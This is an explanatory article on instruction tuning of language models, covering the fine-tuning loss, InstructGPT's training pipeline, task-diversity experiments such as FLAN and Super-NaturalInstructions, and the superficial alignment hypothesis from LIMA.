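# Instruction tuning: teaching language models to follow instructions, and what it costs them

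## What instruction tuning is and what it is meant to achieve

Instruction tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on written instructions paired with good answers. Its purpose is to make the model do what a person asks rather than just continue the text. Developers expect a model tuned on summaries, translations and letters to also handle kinds of requests that were not in its training data. However, tuned models sometimes do worse than before at tasks they could already handle, and researchers disagree about how much this matters, what causes it and whether developers can avoid it.

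### What a base model does with a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next token, usually on a vast collection of web pages, books and code.

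A base model can hold a great deal of knowledge, but it treats a request as text to continue. The usual illustration comes from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, and concerns GPT-3, the company's base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as if the words were "on a random webpage". On a web page, such a line could easily be part of a list of similar lines.

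*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes real outputs of this kind. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, also in French. When they showed it a few lines of code and asked what one of the lists was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam paper. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. GPT-3 can therefore answer at least that question, but a plain request does not reliably get it to do so.

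Users of base models learned to work around this by writing better prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request. A few-shot prompt puts a few worked examples before the request, so that the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style. Finding a good prompt took some effort. Two of the InstructGPT researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions.

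A model trained to predict web text learns to give every plausible continuation its proper share of probability. On the web, a question may be followed by more questions, a wrong answer or abuse, but a person who asks for something wants one particular sort of continuation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call the prediction objective "misaligned" with the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely, and they argue that making a model bigger does not by itself solve the problem.

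### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of example answers. Instruction tuning is SFT with examples that cover many kinds of request. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it learns to predict is a good answer to an instruction.

Let x stand for the instruction and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the example answer. The loss is the number that training pushes down. *PriFT* (2026), a paper on variants of SFT, gives the standard version as the sum of the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

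L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term is for one token of the example answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the instruction and the earlier tokens of that answer. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the lower the probability, the more the token adds.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

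| Token | Probability | Added to the loss | Upward push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| Whole answer | 0.04 | 3.22 | |

(The three parts add up to 0.01 less than the total because of rounding.) The second token accounts for more than two-thirds of the loss. If a training step doubles its probability to 0.2, the loss falls by 0.69. Raising the third token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the loss by only 0.12.

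The last column of the table shows the same thing in terms of logits, the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it computes probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the derivative for the logit of the token in the example answer as p − 1, so a training step raises that logit in proportion to 1 − p. The step lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. In effect, the target is probability 1 for the token in the example and 0 for everything else, including words that would have made an equally good answer.

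*ProFit* (2026) extends the argument from the scores to the model's weights. Under a technical assumption about how the scores depend on the weights, it proves a lower bound on the size of the weight update that a token causes, and the bound rises as the token's probability falls. The bound does not rank every pair of tokens, but it suggests that less likely tokens tend to cause larger updates. An unlikely token may belong to a polite phrase that the base model would rarely have used or to a fact that it has not learned, and standard SFT does not distinguish between the two.

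The formula has no terms for the instruction's tokens. The instruction stays in the input, and the answer's probabilities depend on it, but developers usually set the loss on the instruction's tokens to zero. The model therefore practices answering instructions but not writing them, whereas GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing request by writing instructions.

The convention of training only on the answer tokens has critics. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) puts separate weights between 0 and 1 on the loss for prompt tokens and for answer tokens. It tests 35 combinations on each of five base models with three training sets, for a total of 525 tuned models. The conventional setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the answer) never had the best average over five benchmarks. The best combination beat it by 6.55% in relative terms,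 with individual gains from under 1% to about 20%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because it compares the standard setting with the best of 34 alternatives each time, and one of them will often come out ahead by luck. More surprisingly, training on the prompts alone, with no weight on the answers, often improved instruction following over the base model.

### InstructGPT and the people behind its preferences

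The best-known early attempt to make a general model follow instructions is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3. Developers train later assistants with different and longer procedures, but they still use InstructGPT's stages and vocabulary.

The researchers wanted a model that acts as its user intends, both explicitly and implicitly. The explicit intention is the instruction itself. The implicit intention is what a user would normally take for granted, such as that the answer is true and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. They summed up these aims with a phrase from earlier work, "helpful, honest, and harmless". Nobody could check what the model "believed", so as a substitute for honesty they tested whether its statements were true.

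The people who judged the outputs had not written the prompts, so they had to infer each writer's intention from the text. In practice, the standard was the judgment of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and report that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure therefore aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

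The training had three steps.

1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This is instruction tuning in the sense defined above.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked several outputs (between four and nine) from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting what labelers would prefer.
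3. The fine-tuned model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1, and the final version also trained on some ordinary pretraining text, in order to limit losses on public benchmarks.

The SFT loss used in the first step is only a stand-in for the goal. After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, which would normally be the point to stop training. But labelers' ratings kept rising with more passes, so the researchers made 16.

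Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

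All of these figures are for the full pipeline, including reinforcement learning, not for instruction tuning alone. From worst to best, the paper ranks plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and the model trained further with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations therefore helped more than careful prompting did, but a good part of the final gain came from the later steps.

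The people who supplied the training data also judged the test, which could have biased the results. The researchers hired a separate group of labelers who had written none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts could also have introduced bias, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Both checks support the finding for this kind of customer and labeler, but they provide little evidence about other groups of people.

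The experiment also took far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computing work) and the version with reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Instructions, intentions and values

Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models is that, in most cases, they follow instructions even when doing so could cause real-world harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This was partly by design, because the researchers had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training when the criteria conflicted. In the final evaluation, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared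 about. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that such training may make models easier to misuse and called for models that refuse some instructions.

A model can thus become more aligned in one sense and more dangerous in another. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already separated the senses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things that an AI system might align with, and three of them matter most here:

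- With instructions, the system does what a person tells it to do. The danger is literalism. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and he got exactly that.
- With expressed intentions, it does what the person means. This takes far more understanding, since much of what people mean goes unsaid.
- With values, it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

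Gabriel places three things between intentions and values: a person's revealed preferences, the preferences they would have with full information and sound reasoning, and their interests. The InstructGPT paper cites this list and, for simplicity, chooses the user's inferred intention.

Gabriel objects to stopping there because an intention can itself be irrational, misinformed or malicious. Suppose someone asks for a convincing false story about a neighbour and really wants one. A system that follows instructions will write it, and one that follows intentions will write a version better suited to the person's purpose. A reason to refuse has to come from the neighbour's interests or from a moral rule. Training demonstrations can include refusals, but then somebody has decided which requests to refuse, based on a value the user may not share.

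According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the "helpful, honest, and harmless" formula combines preferences and values, and reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot separate them, because deep moral commitments and passing tastes enter the training data in the same form. It is safest to read "aligned with instructions" narrowly, to mean that the model does what the user requests, as the people who wrote and judged the training answers understood the request. This is useful, but it falls some way short of good conduct.

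### Where instruction tuning stands in current training

Developers now use more stages than InstructGPT had. The clearest public record is the one that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published with their models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, since they released the data and the intermediate versions of the model as well as the final ones. The order is as follows:

1. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text.
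2. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material, chiefly to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering.
3. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to accustom the model to long documents.
4. Supervised fine-tuning.
5. Preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The method here is DPO, short for direct preference optimization.
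6. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes largely from automatic checks, for instance on whether a mathematical answer is right.

The first three stages produce the base model. The last three make up what developers call post-training.

In open reports from 2026, post-training still begins with supervised fine-tuning, but the stages after it have changed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model, describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a stage called on-policy distillation. In this stage the model writes its own answers, and specialist teacher models supply target probabilities for each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same order, with twelve specialist teachers. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from late October, puts on-policy distillation straight after fine-tuning. Its developers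 found that this consistently improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed.

This longer sequence makes the effects of instruction tuning harder to isolate. Models now see instruction data before fine-tuning begins. Ettinger and colleagues included it in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, and NVIDIA added synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning examples to pretraining. Comparing such a model before and after fine-tuning misses the effects of this earlier data. The model that people use has also been through reinforcement learning, so its weaknesses may not come from fine-tuning. Finding which stage caused a gain or loss requires the intermediate versions of the model, which most companies do not release.

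Developers also describe the purpose of the stage differently. *Controllable AI* (2026), which surveys the standard stages, says that fine-tuning elicits and formats capabilities the model already has more than it teaches new ones. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2022 that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and that it could teach little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* presents fine-tuning as the stage that builds the model's foundational capabilities, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes it as covering the full range of reasoning and agent tasks, well beyond the chat format. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists its aims as formatting, instruction following and reasoning style, and its developers went through each dataset only about once, partly to keep the model's range of outputs from narrowing. These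 descriptions are not experimental results, and the datasets behind them differ greatly in size and content.

Researchers hold four main views of what instruction tuning does. The first is that training on many kinds of task teaches a model to follow instructions in general, including for kinds of task absent from its training. The second is that instruction tuning mainly sets the form of answers, while their substance comes from pretraining. The third is that it takes away abilities the model had before. The fourth is that it causes modest losses but larger gains.

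## The view that many kinds of task teach a model to follow instructions in general

According to the most ambitious account of instruction tuning, a model trained on enough kinds of instruction acquires a general ability to work out what a new instruction requires and do it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) expected that a model trained on tasks described in words "will learn to follow instructions and do so even for unseen tasks".

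Suppose a training set contains only translations into French, and every example begins with the same instruction to translate. Because the instruction never changes, it gives no help in predicting the answer. A model can reach the lowest possible loss by translating whatever comes next, and it may go on translating when someone asks it to count the words. Now suppose the same sentence appears under several instructions:

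| Instruction | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | The dog runs. | Le chien court. |
| Put into the past tense | The dog runs. | The dog ran. |
| Count the words | The dog runs. | 3 |
| Name the animal | The dog runs. | dog |

A model that does not use the instruction has to divide its probability among all four answers. If the answers are equally common, the best it can do is give each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39 per answer (the negative natural logarithm of 1/4). A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the model towards using it.

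But a model could memorize four instructions. It could learn one response to the word "French" and another to the word "count", and still fail when someone asks for a list of the verbs. People who hold this view reply that memorizing gets harder as the number of instructions grows. With hundreds of kinds of task in varied wordings, a single procedure that works from the meaning of the instruction is easier to learn than hundreds of separate associations, and it also works on new instructions. The base model already has much of what it needs to learn this procedure, since it has learned from ordinary text what "list" and "verb" mean. The loss doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the general procedure, because a large enough model could memorize hundreds of associations too, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

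### Training with one instruction and with many

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about fixed instructions on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 4,000 moves, always with the instruction to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". Both models then solved more than 90% of ordinary puzzles. When the researchers changed the instruction so that the moves had other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models failed every time. When the researchers kept the new instruction but accepted only the old names, success returned to 90% or more, which showed that the models were still choosing good moves but giving them the old names. Early in training, the models had mostly used the new names correctly, but they stopped as training went on.

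The researchers then gave the four moves random names in each training example and stated those names in the instruction. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. Both models solved 91% of ordinary puzzles, down from 98% and 92%.

Varying the names helped only with reading the instruction. On a larger grid with two boxes, one model's success fell from 19% to 9% and the other's rose from 8% to 12%. The second task was a card game in which the instruction sets the value of the face cards. Training with several values raised success to between 64% and 72% when all face cards were worth 5 or 7, but success stayed at about 10% when they were worth 12, which is larger than any number in the training data. These results confirm that a model can come to ignore an instruction that never varies, but two narrow tasks cannot establish how models treat instructions in general.

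*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) studied how many different instructions a small language model must be trained on before it can follow new ones rather than just memorize those it has seen. The task was artificial. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, so replacing "iss" with "art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The training set always had one million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each they saw, while models trained on more than 1,000 applied new ones well despite seeing fewer examples of each.

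The kinds of rules in the training set also mattered. When the researchers trained models only on rules with a special structure, such as strings of repeated letters, the models failed on less restricted rules unless the training set contained many rules and, ideally, several kinds of structure. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 apply to this artificial task and can't be used to estimate how many instructions a chatbot needs. The general pattern does carry over: models change fairly suddenly from failure to success as variety increases.

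### FLAN

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known test with real tasks. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is favorable) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that express the task as an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. Tuning the model, which they called FLAN, used about 250 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

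To test FLAN on one kind of task, the researchers removed the whole cluster of datasets for that task from the training data, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. They also removed closely related clusters. For example, the model they tested on inference was not trained on any paraphrase datasets.

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's advantage, because for each dataset the researchers used the template that had scored best on a separate set of labeled examples, which someone with a new task would not have. GPT-3 is also a different model with different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, shows the effect of the tuning more directly. FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT on most datasets.

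FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) that ask the model to finish an incomplete sentence or paragraph. These exceptions fit the theory, because a base model already completes text, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of clusters. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory), and trained on between one and seven of the other clusters. The average held-out score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not leveled off at seven. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction tuning lowered held-out scores. The researchers added the clusters in only one order, from the one with the most datasets to the one with the fewest, so the experiment cannot show which clusters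 helped which tasks, or separate the effect of more clusters from the effect of more datasets.

The researchers also tested whether practice on many tasks is enough without written instructions. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters. The version trained on bare inputs had never seen an instruction before the test, which may account for part of its poor result. The version trained on names did worse than FLAN even when the researchers tested it with names too.

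Part of FLAN's gain may still have come from the format of its prompts. For classification tasks, the prompt ended with a list of the permitted answers, both in training and in the held-out clusters. FLAN could have improved on a new cluster partly by learning to pick from a list, which is a much narrower skill than following instructions.

### Larger collections of tasks

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, extended the test to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with instructions from 88 contributors. They held out 12 types and trained T5 models on 757 of the remaining English tasks. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and two worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. They scored answers from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. The largest tuned model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 62.0 on unseen English tasks,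 compared with 30.2 for its base model and 74.3 for a model trained directly on those tasks.

Held-out scores rose roughly log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. More examples of each task helped very little, and performance leveled off at 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could make up for a smaller model. T5-large (about 0.8 billion parameters) scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 48.4 after training on 128.

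However, the skill depended on the form of the instruction. A model trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when the prompt gave a definition but 31.1 when it gave one worked example instead. A model trained on single examples scored 43.9 with an example and 22.1 with a definition. Models trained on both forms could handle either. Training on 757 tasks did not teach these models to handle a form of instruction missing from their training, so wordings and formats seem to need to vary as well as tasks.

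Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta combined eight collections into nearly 2,000 tasks for *OPT-IML* (2022), then tuned versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on 4, 16, 64 or 93 clusters of those tasks. Zero-shot results improved with more clusters, both on held-out clusters and on new tasks from familiar clusters. When the prompt included five worked examples, results were mixed and tended to fall, which may be partly due to how the researchers added the clusters. The first four clusters contained 673 tasks, so even the model tuned on the fewest clusters had seen considerable variety. When the researchers instead increased the number of tasks from 16 to 1,024, held-out results generally improved both with and without worked examples.

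Adding tasks usually adds examples too. *ZeroPrompt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by keeping the total amount of data fixed, using Chinese tasks that came mostly from a company's own products. Models trained on 800 tasks with 128 examples each scored higher than models trained on 80 tasks with 1,280 each, by 4.8 points at 0.4 billion parameters but only 0.7 points at 12 billion.

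### Whether the training tasks resemble the requests

Xu and colleagues also found that adding company tasks did not consistently improve average performance on public datasets. They concluded that their result holds only when the training and test tasks are somewhat similar. The InstructGPT project found the same limit with a much larger model and requests from real users.

In that project, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from T0, a similar collection of public datasets with written instructions. They compared these models with the version they had tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but slightly worse than the model tuned on demonstrations. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks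 with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering, while about 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing.

Ouyang and colleagues inferred that the public datasets were not diverse enough for this use, but the comparison does not isolate diversity. Some of the prompts in the demonstrations came from customers, as in the test, and contractors wrote the other prompts and all the answers. Training on the demonstrations may have worked better because they resembled the test or because their answers were better. A later experiment, LIMA, used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The comparison by Ouyang and colleagues does show that the number of datasets is a poor measure of breadth if they all leave out what people most often ask for.

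*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a related task can matter. The researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic tasks, all for the same number of steps, and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given number. A model trained on four tasks got 0.3% right, and one trained on eight got 72%. The eight tasks included finding the number after a given number, and without it the score fell to 17%. A model trained on 16 tasks, including this one, scored only 21%, or 36% with twice as many training steps. This was not instruction tuning, and in the main comparison models trained on more tasks had less practice on each, but a single related task had a larger effect than doubling the number of tasks from eight to 16.

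### Newer experiments with a fixed amount of data

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used models that are now outdated, but researchers still rely on their conclusions. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions as evidence that diverse instructions are important for adapting a model. Wei and colleagues could remove every inference dataset from the tuning data and be fairly confident that their model had not practiced inference as an instructed task. Developers now include instruction data in earlier stages of training, so it is much harder to be sure that a kind of task is new to a model. Newer studies mostly examine the more practical question of whether greater variety helps when the number of examples is fixed.

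Zhang and colleagues followed their string experiments with a test of this kind on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model. They trained it on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, and replaced part of that data with examples from OpenOrca or Alpaca, two general instruction datasets. The table shows average scores on a range of benchmarks.

| Training data | All tests | Instruction-following test | Tests other than instruction following |
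|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

With 20,000 examples, both mixtures beat the same amount of UltraInteract data alone. They also had a higher overall average than 80,000 UltraInteract examples, but that advantage came from the instruction-following test, which checks whether answers meet stated requirements. On the other tests, the 80,000 UltraInteract examples did as well as the better mixture. Breadth improved instruction following far more than extra narrow data did, and it also raised the other scores when the amount of data was the same.

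Too much variety in the training data can displace examples that a specialist model needs. Zhang and colleagues trained a code model on 20,000 programming examples, and it averaged 64.2 on programming tests. When they replaced 2,000 of those examples with general instructions, the score rose to 67.1, above the 66.4 they got with 75,000 programming examples. When they replaced 5,000, the score was only 64.5.

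For models trained as agents that use software tools, breadth also includes the range of tools. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) calculates the number of training tasks by multiplying the number of simulated apps by the number of tasks per app. As the total grew, it became better to have more apps. The experiments also varied how many sets of background data accompanied each instruction. One set per instruction worked best up to about 500 training examples, two worked best up to about 4,000, and four worked best beyond that. With more training examples, it was better to repeat some instructions with different background data than to make every instruction different.

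### How researchers measure breadth and build mixtures

These studies use different units. Wei and colleagues counted datasets and clusters, Zhang and colleagues counted rules, and the researchers who studied agents counted apps. Counts can differ even for the same collection. Wei and colleagues listed 62 datasets in FLAN, while Iyer and colleagues counted 70 tasks in the version they downloaded. The categories are also partly a matter of convention, since researchers may treat question answering as one type of task or divide it into several.

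Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared three ways of measuring breadth. They started with 117,000 prompts and had one language model write all the answers, so that the quality would be similar throughout. They then built training sets of fixed size that ranged from low to high diversity by one measure at a time:

- Topics are groups of texts with similar overall meaning, which a clustering program finds.
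- Tags are short labels for parts of a text, such as its subject or intent. A language model assigns them, and one text can have several.
- Tokens are the words and parts of words in a text. The researchers counted those of middling frequency, leaving out very common ones such as articles and very rare ones such as typos.

They applied each measure separately to the instructions and the answers. The next table shows how much the score changes from the least to the most diverse training set, according to a line fitted to the results for Llama-2-7B. A score of 50 means the model does as well as one trained on 10,000 randomly chosen examples.

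| What the researchers diversified | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.37 | +1.67 | +1.45 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.93 | +3.75 | +2.07 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics of answers | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.59 |
| Tags of answers | +3.61 | +1.71 | +2.00 |
| Tokens in answers | +5.35 | +6.68 | +10.06 |

A wider range of topics or tags in the instructions helped, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew. More varied vocabulary in the instructions made the model worse. The largest gains came from varied vocabulary in the answers, the part of each example the model learns to predict. Longer answers also correlated with higher scores, but varied vocabulary still helped when all answers were about 500 tokens long.

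Two features of the study limit what it can show about general instruction following. The test prompts were ordinary requests of many kinds, and the researchers did not keep any kind of task out of training. The model that judged the results had also written the training answers, so it may have favored answers in its own style, although the researchers report that other judges gave consistent results.

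Adding more of the same data to a mixture can also stop helping. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), extra examples beyond a certain size brought smaller gains or even losses, probably because they repeated earlier material or added noise. In the same paper, a method for selecting training examples worked best when it deliberately chose varied ones.

Developers who want very broad coverage no longer need people to write each task. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that fills in about 18 million instruction templates, such as a request to summarize some topic, using pretraining documents. For one large collection of documents, this produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, compared with about 620 templates in FLAN. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions, and most produced fewer than 1,000.

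Coverage grows slowly even with this method. If x is the number of documents and y the number of different templates used at least once, the fitted relationship is approximately

y = 16,891 × x^0.24

Doubling the number of documents therefore adds only about 18% more templates, and increasing it tenfold adds about 74% more. There are also fewer skills than templates, since many templates may describe nearly the same task.

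When a model is trained on a broad collection of tasks, a few large sources can crowd out the rest unless their shares are limited. Super-NaturalInstructions made up 71% of the training examples in the eight collections that Iyer and colleagues combined. They tried ten mixtures and chose one that cut its share to 25%. The mixture that left out the four smallest sources gave the worst results. *ADAPT* (2025) compares three ways of dividing a fixed number of training tokens among 20 types of task: giving each type an equal share, giving larger shares to types with more data, and learning the shares during training.

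## The view that instruction tuning mainly sets the form of answers

Experiments with many kinds of task show that tuned models can handle new requests, but not how much of that ability comes from the tuning. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

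A base model has learned to continue forum threads, exam papers, lists of writing prompts and much else. When it receives a question, it divides its probability among continuations in all these formats. If f stands for a format, the probability of an answer y to a request x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(f | x) × p(y | x, f)

where the sum runs over the formats. The first factor is the probability of a format, and the second is the probability of the answer within that format. In these terms, the hypothesis says that tuning mostly changes the first factor.

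Suppose a base model answers factual questions directly 3% of the time, and 90% of those answers are correct. It then answers correctly 2.7% of the time. If tuning raises the share of direct answers to 95% and changes nothing else, the model answers correctly about 86% of the time, although it has learned no new facts.

Zhou and colleagues predict that a small set of examples should be enough if the model only has to learn a format. The hypothesis also implies that tuning should destroy little, because the model keeps the knowledge and abilities it learned in pretraining. A tuned model might still do worse on a test that needs a format it no longer uses.

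### LIMA

To test the first prediction, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, so they removed, for example, Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

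The test had 300 prompts, most of them written by a second group of the paper's authors. Crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another model, and chose the better one or called it a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 58% with Google's Bard (the April 2023 versions of Claude and Bard). They also preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which is the same base model tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

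The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because the two models have the same pretraining. It shows that 1,000 carefully prepared examples can beat a much larger set prepared with less care, but not that 52,000 carefully prepared examples would do no better than 1,000. The test may also have been a little easy for LIMA, since the two groups of authors had been in contact and their prompts reflected some shared ideas.

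LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the data and retrained the model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch, so this is good evidence that pretraining had supplied most of the skill.

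Zhou and colleagues also examined what makes a small training set work. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- With 2,000 examples from each source, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave significantly better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all of the "how to" kind. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
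- Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by about 0.5 points.
- Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

People who hold this view therefore value variety too, but see little use in a large number of examples. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that extra examples of the same task helped very little. The two views differ on why variety matters. People who think a model has to learn a general procedure for following instructions say variety forces it to learn one, while people who think it only has to learn a format say variety teaches it that the format applies to every kind of request.

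Nearly all of the evidence from LIMA is ratings. Readers easily notice whether an answer is clear, polite and well organized, but they may miss a wrong step in a calculation. Ratings can therefore show that 1,000 examples are enough to produce answers people like, but they are weaker evidence that more training would not have made the answers more accurate.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

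If tuning only selects a format, a prompt might be able to select it instead. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its first three in 92.2%. Where the models disagreed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello" and "However", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The models also disagreed less as the answer went on.

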